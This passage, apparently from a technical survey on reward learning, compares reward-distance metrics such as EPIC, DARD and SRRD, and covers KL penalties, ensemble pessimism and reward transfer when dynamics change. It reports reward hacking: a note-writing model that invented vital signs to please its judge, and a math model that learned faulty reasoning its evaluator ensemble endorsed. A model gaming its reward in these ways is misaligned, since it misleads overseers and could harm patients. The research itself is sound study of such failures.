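Dandapanthula and colleagues obtained a similar result with full training on medical notes. Their judge rewarded complete documentation, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. They labeled eight notes for each method, had another language model revise the judge's instructions, and trained the note-writing model with the revised judge.

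| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labeling the original model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labeling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The two trained models differed in quality by 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. This is good evidence that the choice of what to label can matter more than having a label budget at all. But it comes from one task and three random seeds, and the reference scores came from GPT-5.6 Terra, not physicians.

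Labeling text from an optimized language model is usually safe because nobody has to act on the text. For a car or a surgical robot, testing the reward where the policy goes means running the policy, which has the same costs and dangers as the rollout method. A simulator helps only if it is accurate in the unusual states that the policy reaches.

Comparing two rewards this way also requires test cases from both of their policies. If all the cases come from the policy trained on reward A, the test is likely to reveal A's overrated transitions but not B's, and B will look better than it is. Pooling cases from both policies gives a fairer comparison, but every new candidate reward requires training another policy.

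### Keeping the policy near the data

Developers can restrict the policy instead of extending the test. The KL penalty does this, and raising β from 1 to 2 in the tilting example reduces the overrated answer's share from 52% to 3.2%. But the penalty limits rare good answers as much as rare bad ones. If the answer's true reward were 7, the policy would lose most of the possible gain.

A limit on KL divergence also allows large increases in the probability of rare answers, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. With a limit of 0.5, a policy can still give an answer with reference probability 0.001 about 13% of the time, and one with reference probability one in a million 5% of the time, a 50,000-fold increase. The chi-squared divergence, which equals C² − 1 when the training answers come from the reference, grows with the square of the ratio. A limit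 of 1 on it would restrict the same two answers to about 3.3% and 0.1%, and would keep C below 1.42.

The way developers calculate the penalty can weaken it further. They estimate KL divergence from sampled answers, and a few samples with extreme probability ratios can make training unstable. Tang and colleagues analyze a common remedy, which is to clip each log ratio to between −τ and τ. A smaller τ reduces sampling noise but makes the objective differ from the intended one, and more data can't remove that difference.

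Clipping reduces the penalty most for the answers that the penalty should restrain. In the example with β = 1, a policy that always gives the overrated answer scores 7 − 6.9 = 0.1 under the ordinary objective, less than the 0.74 of the policy that gives it 52% of the time. Clipping at τ = 2 lowers the penalty for always giving it from 6.9 to 2. The score rises to 5, the highest possible under the clipped objective, so the optimal policy always gives the overrated answer.

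In tasks with many steps, a penalty on actions may not keep the policy in familiar states. Suppose the reference policy sends the tea robot into the cellar in 1 run in 100. A new policy that always enters the cellar, but otherwise acts like the reference, incurs a KL penalty of ln(100) = 4.6 per run at β = 1, even if the robot then stays in the cellar for 1,000 steps. A limit on the divergence between how often each policy is in each state would count all of those steps. This limit is harder to enforce because state visits depend on the environment as well as the policy and have to be estimated from runs.

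*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the regret when a reward learned in one setting is used in another. The bound is the error in estimated long-run values times a constant. With its other quantities held fixed, the constant is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), to the inverse of the temperature, and to the square root of the largest ratio between the optimal policy's visits and the data's. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore makes the constant ten times as large. The bound assumes that the optimal policy gives every action some minimum probability.

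### Marking down uncertain rewards

A more selective approach penalizes the policy only where the learned reward is uncertain. Developers can train several reward models on different samples of the data or from different random starting points, and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. They then optimize a lower-bound score, such as the average prediction minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

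This can reverse the comparison between two policies. Suppose the ensemble predicts a return of 10 for one policy, with a standard deviation of 4, and 8 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first has the higher mean, but subtracting one standard deviation (k = 1) gives 6 for the first and 7.5 for the second. The order changes at about k = 0.57, so at k = 0.5 the first policy would still win, by 8 to 7.75. The data do not determine k, and a large value will reject policies that are better but unfamiliar.

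In theory, lower bounds reduce the coverage a tester needs. Suppose each policy's lower-bound score is no higher than its true return, and the developer chooses the policy with the highest score. The chosen policy's true return is at least its own score, which is at least the score of the best policy, π*. Regret is therefore at most the gap between π*'s true return and its lower-bound score. Large underestimates for other policies don't increase this limit, so the data need to cover π* well but not every policy that optimization might produce.

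*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves regret bounds of both kinds. Its bound for a greedy policy, which maximizes the learned reward, depends on coverage of all the policies under consideration, while its bound for the pessimistic policy depends on a weaker coverage condition. It also points out that calculating a valid lower bound is difficult in practice, because the developer must know in advance roughly how far the best available model is from the truth. A worst-case value for this distance is always valid but can be too crude to be useful.

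### When ensemble members share errors

Disagreement among models measures uncertainty well only if their errors differ. In the tilting example, suppose some members of a five-model ensemble overrate the rare answer by 7 and the rest score it correctly. The table gives that answer's share of the policy's output at β = 1.

| Members that overrate the answer | Share with the average score | Share with the average minus one standard deviation |
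|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 3 of 5 | 6.3% | 0.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 21% | 1.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 52% | 52% |

The lower-bound score is much safer than the average until every ensemble member makes the same mistake, at which point the standard deviation is zero and neither score helps.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) argues for averaging an ensemble of reward functions. It bounds the difference in expected reward between two trained models by the distance between their reward functions under the reference, and derives how fast the ensemble's average approaches the true reward. This supports ensembles to the extent that averaging cancels the members' errors, but averaging cannot cancel an error they all make. The distance under the reference also has to be very small to be reassuring, since the single wrong reward in the tilting example has a root-mean-square error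 of 0.22 but overestimates the policy's value by 3.7.

According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), empirical work shows that ensembles often reduce overoptimization, especially if their members already differ before being fine-tuned as reward models. But members trained on related data, with related architectures and preference labels, can share the errors that optimization finds. Changing only the random seed for the final stage of training therefore does little to make their errors independent.

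*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a case in which an ensemble failed. Several language models evaluated another model's solutions to grade-school math problems from GSM8K, and their combined judgment served as the reward. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while true accuracy fell, as had also happened with a single evaluator. The model had learned patterns of faulty reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed. Subtracting a multiple of the evaluators' disagreement from the reward would probably have done little to prevent this, because they mostly agreed on the faulty solutions.

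## Do impossible transitions distort the ranking of learned rewards?

The five-cell example showed that errors on impossible transitions can make EPIC rank a ruinous reward above a harmless one, but its errors were invented. Wulfe and colleagues tested whether the errors of trained networks have the same effect. They computed EPIC and DARD distances for several rewards in two simulated tasks, then trained policies on each reward to see which distances predicted the policies' returns.

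### Two tasks and six rewards

In Bouncing Balls, an agent chooses accelerations to reach a goal while avoiding moving balls. It earns a reward when it gets close enough to the goal, and the simulator then moves both the agent and the goal, continuing until the episode ends after 400 steps. In Reacher, a robotic arm earns a bonus for bringing its tip to a target and receives penalties for distance from the target and for large actions. EPIC pairs states at random, which makes the agent teleport in the first task and the arm's joints jump in the second.

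Wulfe and colleagues adjusted both tasks to suit the methods. Bouncing Balls has no natural end, so starting states and next states have the same distribution, as EPIC requires. In Reacher, they added the bonus and lengthened the time step so that neighboring transitions would have clearly different rewards, which DARD needs.

They compared six rewards in each task:

- True reward is the task's own reward, which also scores the policies.
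- Shaped is the true reward plus potential shaping based on the distance to the goal.
- Feasibility equals Shaped on possible transitions and returns random noise with a standard deviation of 1 on impossible ones.
- Regress is a neural network fitted to Shaped on transitions from a policy's runs.
- Regress OOD (for "out of distribution") is a similar network, but its training data combine each state with actions and next states drawn at random from the dataset, as EPIC's averages do.
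- Pref is a network fitted to comparisons between stretches of behavior, which a program generated from true returns.

Wulfe and colleagues hand-picked the features for the Bouncing Balls networks, including the squared distances mentioned earlier, to make the networks vulnerable to unfamiliar transitions. The results for this task therefore indicate how large the problem can be rather than how large it usually is. The Reacher networks received the plain state, action and next state, so Reacher is the fairer test.

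Coverage came from either random actions or an expert policy. Wulfe and colleagues repeated the whole process for each of five random seeds, from collecting data to training a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The standard errors therefore include variation between training runs. For the results below, DARD used the known transition models described earlier, not learned ones.

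These are the results for Bouncing Balls, with distances measured from the true reward:

| Reward | EPIC, random coverage | EPIC, expert coverage | DARD, random coverage | DARD, expert coverage | True return (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.61 ± 0.41 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 ± 0.20 |
| Feasibility | 0.642 | 0.601 | 0 | 0 | 12.2 ± 0.11 |
| Regress OOD | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 11.9 ± 0.13 |
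| Regress | 0.690 | 0.613 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 12.0 ± 0.13 |
| Pref | 0.697 | 0.650 | 0.110 | 0.060 | 10.8 ± 0.13 |

And these are the results for Reacher:

| Reward | EPIC, random coverage | EPIC, expert coverage | DARD, random coverage | DARD, expert coverage | True return (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 ± 1.13 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 ± 3.22 |
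| Feasibility | 0.529 | 0.221 | 0 | 0 | 83.4 ± 0.68 |
| Regress OOD | 0.027 | 0.061 | 0.031 | 0.130 | 80.4 ± 0.86 |
| Regress | 0.182 | 0.175 | 0.050 | 0.184 | 82.3 ± 1.30 |
| Pref | 0.165 | 0.170 | 0.064 | 0.251 | 32.8 ± 4.99 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC's distance of 0.690 for Regress corresponds to a correlation of only 0.05 with the true reward, yet policies trained on Regress did as well as those trained on Shaped. DARD's distance of 0.028 corresponds to a correlation of 0.998, which fits the policies' returns much better.

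### What the two controls isolate

The Feasibility reward isolates the effect of impossible transitions because its only errors are on those transitions. Policies trained on it were as good as any in both tasks. DARD correctly gives it a distance of zero from the true reward, but EPIC gives it a large one.

In Bouncing Balls under random coverage, EPIC's distance for Feasibility is 0.642, the same as the raw Pearson distance between the true and shaped rewards. This match suggests that EPIC's correction disappears and the shaping stays, because nearly all the state pairs in its averages return noise, which averages out to about zero. A learned reward can therefore mislead EPIC without huge errors on impossible transitions, if its values there carry no information about the potentials.

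Regress OOD provides a similar check for trained networks. It has the same architecture as Regress and was fitted to the same target, and their policies earned similar returns. But under random coverage, EPIC puts Regress nearly 50 times as far from the true reward as Regress OOD in Bouncing Balls, and almost seven times as far in Reacher. The only deliberate difference between the networks is their training transitions, so this is strong evidence that extrapolation to impossible transitions inflates EPIC's distances.

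It also suggests a remedy: training rewards on shuffled transitions. This was easy in the experiment because a formula supplied the labels. Human labelers would have to decide how much reward to give an arm for an impossible jump, and their answers might not follow the shaping that EPIC is meant to cancel.

DARD's distance in Reacher is also lower for Regress OOD than for Regress (0.031 against 0.050 under random coverage). Wulfe and colleagues take this as a sign that the slightly unrealistic transitions in DARD's last term have some negative effect. Another possible reason is that shuffling gave Regress OOD more varied training data.

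### How firm the reversal in Reacher is

Inflated distances would do little harm if EPIC still ranked the rewards correctly, but in Reacher it puts Pref closer to the true reward than Regress. Regress should be closer, since it led to better policies in both tasks. This comparison is the important one because Regress and Pref are the two learned rewards that someone might have to choose between.

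The next table shows Pref's distance minus Regress's, so a positive number means the two are ranked correctly. The standard errors are calculated from the published ones, assuming the errors in the two distances are independent.

| Task and coverage | Gap under EPIC | Gap under DARD |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, random | 0.007 ± 0.003 | 0.082 ± 0.007 |
| Bouncing Balls, expert | 0.037 ± 0.013 | 0.047 ± 0.003 |
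| Reacher, random | −0.017 ± 0.011 | 0.014 ± 0.003 |
| Reacher, expert | −0.005 ± 0.008 | 0.067 ± 0.019 |

EPIC's reversal in Reacher is about 1.5 standard errors under random coverage and 0.6 under expert coverage. With five seeds, differences of this size could easily be chance, so the experiment does not establish that EPIC systematically ranks the worse reward higher. It does show that EPIC fails to separate a reward whose policies earn 82.3 from one whose policies earn 32.8. DARD separates them by 3.6 to 4.8 standard errors.

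The failure to separate the rewards is itself harmful to someone who has only one trained copy of each. If the means and standard errors are taken at face value and the distances are normally distributed across seeds, a single comparison under random coverage would favor Pref about 75% of the time with EPIC and 2% of the time with DARD. EPIC's figure is very uncertain, but even at 50% it would be no better than chance.

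The reversal between Feasibility and Pref is much clearer. EPIC puts Feasibility, whose policies earn 83.4, at 0.529, and Pref at 0.165. That gap is more than 90 standard errors, and still more than five under expert coverage. However, Feasibility is artificial, because real networks do not produce pure noise the moment a transition becomes impossible. The comparison therefore shows that a firm reversal can happen, but not that it happens between rewards learned from data.

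In Bouncing Balls, EPIC ranks Pref last under both coverage distributions. This order is right even though both distances are greatly inflated, since Pref had the lowest return of all the rewards except the unshaped true reward, which is harder to learn from. However, under random coverage the gap between the distances is only 1% of their size.

Wulfe and colleagues also report the raw Pearson distance, which puts Pref farther away than Regress in three of the four cases, while EPIC does so in two. Under random coverage in Bouncing Balls, the raw distance's gap between the two rewards is 0.026, almost four times EPIC's. The raw distance probably does better here because Regress and Pref contain similar shaping, which affects both their distances about equally. For these two rewards, EPIC's correction seems to have been worse than no correction. The raw distance would lose this advantage if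 the candidates contained different shaping.

### How much the results say about DARD

Yu and colleagues describe DARD as "more predictive and accurate" than EPIC. Results for learned rewards in the two tasks support that description, but each task has only one clearly worse learned reward. The evidence that DARD correctly ranks learned rewards by the quality of their policies therefore consists of two correct decisions, each repeated with a second coverage distribution.

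The distances also have no consistent relation to lost return. In Reacher, Pref's DARD distance under random coverage is 0.064, and its policies earn 60% less than those trained on Regress. In Bouncing Balls, Pref's distance is 0.110, and the loss is only 10%. A tester who saw only the 0.064 distance would probably not expect a loss as large as 60%, since that distance corresponds to a correlation of 0.992.

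Pref's low return in Reacher may not be entirely due to errors in the reward, either. Its standard error of 4.99 over five seeds implies a standard deviation of about 11 between runs, far more than for the other rewards. Some of the loss could come from PPO failing to optimize the reward well, a kind of false negative the rollout method is prone to. In that case, the similarity DARD measured between the two rewards would be accurate, and its correct ranking of them would be partly luck.

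To test DARD on a wider range of rewards, Wulfe and colleagues generated 128 random rewards for Reacher. Each combined the task's three components, with random weights from 0 to 1 for distance and action size and from −1 to 1 for the bonus. They then trained a policy on each reward. Under both coverage distributions, policies trained on rewards with small DARD distances generally earned high true returns. Much of this pattern depends on the sign of the bonus, because a negative bonus teaches the arm to stay away from the target.

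Some exceptions had a small distance but a low return because the reward consisted almost entirely of the bonus, so the arm received little guidance until it happened to reach the target. According to Wulfe and colleagues' earlier experiments, longer training would have fixed this. Other rewards had a large distance under random coverage but a high return. They barely penalized large actions, so the arm moved violently for a few steps and then stayed at the target. Random actions are often large, so the weak penalty seemed more important than it was for the finished policy.

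This experiment does not test whether impossible transitions distort the ranking of learned rewards, because all 128 rewards are formulas with sensible values everywhere, so there are no extrapolation errors for DARD to avoid. Wulfe and colleagues also report no EPIC distances for comparison. *STARC*'s correlations in random environments have the same limitation.

In a more relevant test, Wulfe and colleagues drew 100 datasets of each sample size and measured how much the average distance varied. EPIC and DARD were about equally stable for the true reward with added noise. DARD was more stable for Regress, while EPIC was more stable for Regress OOD. This would be expected if extrapolation is the cause, because each new sample of state pairs contains a different set of transitions unfamiliar to Regress. Regress OOD was trained on such transitions, so the additional pairs work like additional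 data.

### DARD's failure in the maze

DARD did badly in PointMaze, where Gleave and colleagues had gotten their good results with EPIC. Wulfe and colleagues trained a regression reward there, measured its distance from the true reward, and then repeated the experiment with a time step five times as long.

| | Original time step | Time step five times as long |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, random coverage | 0.015 | 0.006 |
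| EPIC, expert coverage | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| DARD, random coverage | 0.195 | 0.016 |
| DARD, expert coverage | 0.480 | 0.048 |
| Return, trained on the true reward | −4.73 ± 0.48 | −2.10 ± 0.06 |
| Return, trained on the regression reward | −8.02 ± 0.95 | −2.59 ± 0.10 |

With the original step, DARD's distances are 13 to 14 times EPIC's. The longer step reduces them at least tenfold, bringing them much closer to EPIC's. This supports Wulfe and colleagues' explanation that short steps leave neighboring transitions with nearly identical rewards.

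The problem is easiest to see when the reward depends only on the current state. EPIC's canonical form is then γ times the reward of s′, minus a constant. DARD's is γ times the difference between the reward of s′ and the average reward of the states the agent could have reached from s. DARD therefore compares states that are one step apart, rather than states across the whole maze as EPIC does.

Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1 across the maze but only 0.02 among the possible next states, and the learned reward has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. For EPIC, the errors are 1% as large as the real differences, so the distance is about 0.005. For DARD, they are half as large, so the distance is about 0.23. If a longer time step raises the standard deviation among next states to 0.1, DARD's distance falls to about 0.05.

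To make this repair, Wulfe and colleagues changed the time step of the whole environment and trained the reward in the new version. A tester who receives a finished reward cannot simply apply it to longer steps, because its training data did not include steps of that length. The problem is unlikely to be confined to this maze, since robot tasks commonly have short time steps and rewards that change smoothly, such as the negative distance to a goal.

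EPIC did well there partly because the true reward ignores the next state. The learned reward also contained little shaping, because Wulfe and colleagues, following Gleave and colleagues, fitted it to the unshaped true reward. With the original step and random coverage, the raw Pearson distance was 0.007, lower than EPIC's 0.015. Shaping therefore needed no correction, and impossible transitions had little effect on the correction EPIC made.

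The maze experiment included only one learned reward, so its results don't show DARD ranking two learned rewards incorrectly. That reward may also have been less accurate than the one in Gleave and colleagues' experiment, where policies trained on the regression reward scored −5.47. Wulfe and colleagues could not reproduce that figure exactly. Some of DARD's large distance might therefore reflect real errors that EPIC gave little weight.

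### Later uses of EPIC

Researchers have continued to use EPIC for learned rewards, sometimes with coverage limited to possible transitions. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) used two such coverage distributions, one uniform over feasible transitions and one from a nearly optimal policy, to evaluate rewards learned from preferences while a policy was training. Distances from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 time steps, which suggests that further training made the rewards worse. But EPIC's averages still include impossible transitions, so the distance can also rise because the learned rewards changed on those transitions.

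It would help to measure directly how far the test transitions lie from the reward's training data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) used EPIC alongside a separate estimate of distribution shift. For each learned reward, it took 50 trajectories from the reward's training data and 50 from the policy trained on that reward, and fitted a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's outputs were used to estimate the KL divergence between the two sets. A tester could apply the same technique to the state pairs that EPIC or DARD averages over.

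EPIC can also fail to predict returns for reasons other than impossible transitions. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, it failed on rewards written as code, which involve no extrapolation by a network. The trained policies improved over successive rounds even though the rewards came no closer to the reference. On individual tasks, the rank correlation between distance and score ranged from -0.4 to 0.4. The comparison used only 128 samples for EPIC's averages, against 32,768 in the standard setting, which may have added noise.

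### When rewards exist only for recorded transitions

Nyanhongo and colleagues made the most extensive later comparison of EPIC and DARD. They studied a related problem, in which only recorded transitions have rewards. Impossible transitions therefore have no reward, whereas a learned reward function would give them unreliable ones. Possible transitions that nobody recorded have no reward either.

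These missing transitions keep shaping from fully canceling. Suppose a program has to average the reward over eight transitions that leave state s, but only two are on record. If it adds up those two and divides by eight, the correction is only about a quarter of the right size, and three-quarters of the −Φ(s) term remains. Nyanhongo and colleagues showed this with eight states and 1,000 sets of random potentials. They calculated EPIC's canonical value for one transition, which should have been the same for every set. Its standard deviation was 0 with all transitions on record, 2.84 with about a third missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing.

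Their method, SRRD, rewrites a reward as

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ stands for states that follow s′, and S₂ for states that follow s and don't end the task. S₃ covers all the starting states in the data, and S₄ the states that follow them. S₅ stands for states that follow S₁, and S₆ for states that follow S₂. The first three terms inside the brackets leave behind the potentials of S₁ to S₄, and the last four terms cancel them. The last four terms also introduce the potentials of S₅ and S₆, but each of these appears twice with opposite signs, so these cancel too.

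Even the last two terms, which may need impossible transitions, should have some of their required transitions in the recorded data, because S₁ is part of S₄ and S₂ is part of S₃. DARD's last term has no such supply of recorded transitions.

Nyanhongo and colleagues tested the methods on a 20 × 20 grid and on a simplified Bouncing Balls task. They created a reward and a shaped copy, sampled each with up to 2,000 runs of a random policy, and measured the distance between the samples. The correct distance was always 0. When the agent occasionally jumped to a random state, SRRD approached 0 fastest as the number of runs grew, and DARD generally came second. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, more runs could not fill the gaps in the samples, because most of the missing transitions were impossible. In that setting, EPIC did little better than the raw Pearson distance.

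Some of EPIC's disadvantage comes from dividing each sum by the number of transitions expected rather than the number recorded. When Nyanhongo and colleagues divided by the number recorded, the results generally improved for sparse data, although SRRD remained ahead.

Another of their experiments shows that SRRD can leave a lot of shaping in place too. They took a reward learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning on a 15 × 15 grid and compared two differently shaped samples of it. The distance should again have been 0, but SRRD gave values between 0.56 and 0.64, depending on the policy that collected the samples. EPIC and DARD gave 0.63 to 0.70, close to the 0.71 expected for unrelated rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues treat 0.58, SRRD's result with all feasible transitions included, as the benchmark for this test. That is reasonable for measuring the effect of the sampling policy,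 but it obscures that all three methods gave large distances between equivalent rewards.

They also tested the distances on a practical task, which was to identify the agent behind a set of recorded runs. They derived a reward from each set, either by inverse reinforcement learning or from a formula or game score, and assigned it to the agent whose known rewards were closest. The experiment covered seven domains with four kinds of reward each. They range from the grid to the video games StarCraft II and Montezuma's Revenge, a collection of robot demonstrations called Robomimic, and MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. Averaged over the four kinds of reward, the percentages of correct identifications were:

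| Domain | Raw Pearson | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 72.9 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Bouncing Balls | 49.4 | 52.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| Drone combat | 70.0 | 74.8 | 74.2 | 80.7 |
| StarCraft II | 72.5 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 67.7 | 70.1 | 69.4 | 71.8 |
| Robomimic | 81.7 | 84.5 | 82.1 | 87.1 |
| MIMIC-IV | 56.7 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 60.9 |

SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward type, and significantly more accurate than DARD in 24. Neither of the two older methods was better overall. DARD was more accurate in six of the eight combinations from the grid and Bouncing Balls domains, but EPIC was more accurate in 14 of the 20 from the other domains. DARD's advantage in Wulfe and colleagues' experiments therefore did not carry over to larger problems where only recorded rewards were available.

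This is weaker evidence about ranking than it may appear, because identifying agents requires rewards from the same agent to be close together. It does not require good rewards to be closer to the true reward than bad ones. Nyanhongo and colleagues also did not train policies on the rewards they compared, so their results cannot show which distance best predicts returns.

One of their additional experiments is more relevant to the dispute over learned rewards. They used regression to estimate the missing rewards in Bouncing Balls, most of which belonged to impossible transitions, and included the estimates when computing the distances. When the true reward was a polynomial function of the state and action, the estimates were good and generally improved all three methods. When it was sinusoidal or random, the estimates were poor and it was usually better to leave them out. EPIC depended most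 on the estimates and SRRD least. Values on impossible transitions can therefore help a comparison if the model extrapolates well, which depends largely on the shape of the true reward. Someone testing a learned reward usually doesn't know that shape and has no true rewards on impossible transitions to check against.

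## What happens when the environment changes after training

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC for cases where the environment may change between training and deployment, while Wulfe and colleagues, who designed DARD, expect the dynamics to stay roughly the same. Which assumption is safer depends on the kind of change, and both methods fail under some changes.

### A grid where the agent can slip

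Gleave and colleagues use two hand-written rewards for a 3 × 3 grid, called Path and Cliff, to illustrate their concern. If every move goes where the agent intends, the two rewards have the same best policy, which is to walk along the middle row. If the agent often slips in the wrong direction, the best policy for Cliff changes to walking along the top row, which incurs a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of falling into a "cliff" with a reward of −4.

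To estimate where the switch happens, suppose the agent can slip only once on the way, with probability p, and ignore discounting and anything that happens after a fall. The agent then loses an average of 4p in reward by taking the middle row and 1 by taking the top row, so the top row is better once p exceeds 25%.

In the grid without slipping, the rollout method could make the two rewards wrongly appear equivalent. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, even though Gleave and colleagues drew the coverage distribution from the same grid.

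The example shows a weakness in the rollout method, but not in methods that use the dynamics. Both rewards depend only on the cell the agent leaves and the cell it enters, and a slip leads to a cell the agent could also have entered on purpose. The two rewards therefore already disagree about moves that are possible without slipping, although no good policy makes those moves. A STARC distance computed in the grid without slipping must be above zero, because if the rewards differed only by scaling and shaping on the moves possible there, they would still share a best policy after slipping began.

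### A door between the ends of the row

The problem is harder when the change creates new transitions. In the five-cell row, reward A was exact on every possible move but 15 too high for jumps between cells 0 and 4. Reward B added 1.1 for every step ending in cell 0. Suppose a door joins the two ends at deployment, so moving left from cell 0 leads to cell 4 and moving right from cell 4 leads to cell 0.

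Reward A now gives 15 for going through the door to cell 0 and 16 for coming back. Its best policy reaches cell 4 on the second step and spends the other 98 steps going back and forth through the door. Only 49 of those steps end in cell 4, so the true return falls from 99 to 50. The DARD distance for reward A was 0 on the original row, so it did not reveal this problem.

The table compares the two buildings. The distances with the door use the new dynamics and give equal weight to the 15 moves now possible.

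| | A, no door | B, no door | A, with door | B, with door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return of the best policy for the reward | 99 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| EPIC distance from the true reward | 0.477 | 0.450 | 0.531 | 0.468 |
| DARD distance from the true reward | 0 | 0.406 | 0.550 | 0.489 |

EPIC signaled a problem with reward A before the door existed, but it ranks reward B as better than A in both buildings, and B's policy always goes to cell 0 and stays there. With the door, DARD detects the fault in A but now also ranks B as better. A STARC distance based on VAL does the same, with distances of 0.42 for A and 0.37 for B (using a uniformly random policy and γ close to 1).

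This is less of a mistake than it looks, because STARC considers all policies. Under reward A, a robot that waits in cell 0 and makes one round trip through the door every 31 steps earns as much per step as one that stays in cell 4, but its true return is about 97% lower. Across all policies, then, A is nearly as bad as B, although someone who intends to optimize fully should still choose A.

The EPIC distance can also be very small even when the true return drops sharply. If reward A were only 0.6 too high on the two jumps, going back and forth would still earn an average of 1.1 per step, compared with 1 for staying in cell 4. The true return would again drop to 50, but the EPIC distance over the original 13 moves would be only 0.08. EPIC's regret bound would cover the building with a door only if the tester already suspected that there might be a door and included its transitions in the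 coverage distribution.

### What a tester has to know in advance

Wulfe and colleagues defend DARD's assumption by pointing out that dynamics are unlikely to change much in many physical settings. This is convincing for a robot arm that stays bolted to the same bench, but the dynamics of a reinforcement learning task include more than the laws of physics. They also include the floor plan for a home robot and other drivers' reactions for a self-driving car. The tester therefore has to know that nothing affecting the next state will change, which is a much stronger claim than saying that physics will stay the same.

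This requirement complicates one use that Wulfe and colleagues propose, checking a retrained reward against its predecessor, because developers retrain when the data keep changing. Those changes may not involve the dynamics. Wibowo and colleagues list five parts of the interaction that can change: the starting states, the observations, the way the policy's actions are carried out, the transition dynamics and the rewards. They leave identifying the changed part from observed data to future research. A developer who sees the data drift may therefore be unable to tell whether DARD's assumption still holds.

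The other defense is to recompute the distance with the new dynamics. *STARC* allows this because it defines its distances relative to a particular environment, and its theorems hold for any transition function. DARD allows it too. In the five-cell example, the tester wouldn't need new runs. Updating only the transition model and keeping the original 13 moves as coverage raises reward A's DARD distance from 0 to 0.51.

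Recomputing the distance requires knowing the new dynamics before deployment. This suits a planned move to a second building with a known floor plan, but it doesn't help if someone installs a door without telling anyone. If there are a few plausible changes, the tester can calculate a distance for each and look at the largest. The true reward, or a stand-in for it, must also be reliable on the new transitions. A stand-in fitted to data from the old building may be as arbitrary on those transitions as the reward under test.

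EPIC requires the least knowledge of the environment, but that doesn't make its results right for every environment. EPIC separated two good rewards from two very bad ones when Gleave and colleagues moved a wall in a maze, the only experiment here that changed the environment. Nobody appears to have compared EPIC, DARD and STARC on learned rewards before and after a change in dynamics.

### Carrying a learned reward to new dynamics

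All of these methods assume that a reward remains useful in a new environment. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the usual argument, which it credits to Stuart Russell, that even a slight change, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward still applies. This is correct for the true reward, but Skalse and colleagues prove that a learned reward can fail after exactly this sort of change.

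Their theorem starts with any reward R₁, any old and new dynamics, and any function L(s, a), which can be as absurd as one likes. There is always a second reward R₂ with two properties:

- Under the old dynamics, R₂ differs from R₁ only by S′-redistribution, so every action in every state has the same average reward under both.
- Under the new dynamics, the average reward of R₂ is L(s, a) for every state and action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

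The proof requires the values of R₂ to satisfy two linear equations for each such state and action, one for the old average and one for the new. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions can't be multiples of each other.

In the earlier tea example, the robot gets through the sticking door on 80% of its attempts and otherwise stays in the hall. Suppose someone oils the hinges and the robot's success rate rises to 90%.

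| Reward for entering the study | Reward for staying in the hall | Average at 80% | Average at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| 0 | 40 | 8 | 4 |
| −208 | 872 | 8 | −100 |

Before the repair, these rewards lead to the same behavior. Afterwards, a robot with the last reward would wait in the hall forever instead of trying the door.

The theorem applies to any data source that reveals only what can be worked out from the long-run values of actions. This includes an expert's policy, whether the expert is optimal or makes mistakes in the ways standard models assume. The theorem doesn't apply to the idealized preference data described earlier, which fix the rewards of 10 and 0 separately, so oiling the hinges causes no problem. But those data still provide no information about the move from the kitchen to the study if the old building had no door between them.

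*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* correctly stresses that there is no guarantee even when the old and new dynamics are nearly the same. But a small change can do this much damage only if the rewards are extreme. If the door's success rate rises from 80% to 81%, the average can be −100 only if the rewards for the two outcomes are 10,800 apart. If a tester knows that the two rewards differ by at most 10, the average can shift by no more than 0.1. A bounded reward is therefore fairly safe under small changes in probability. A new doorway is a large change by this measure, because it completely changes where an action leads.

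### Rewards that ignore the next state

Skalse and colleagues note that their theorem depends on rewards that take the next state as an input. If the reward depends only on the state and action, S′-redistribution is no longer possible, but shaping can remain. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) explains why this is a problem. When each action in a given state has a single outcome, a reward can include shaping for the next state without taking that state as an input. If the dynamics then change, the same action may lead to a different state, but the reward still includes the shaping for the old one.

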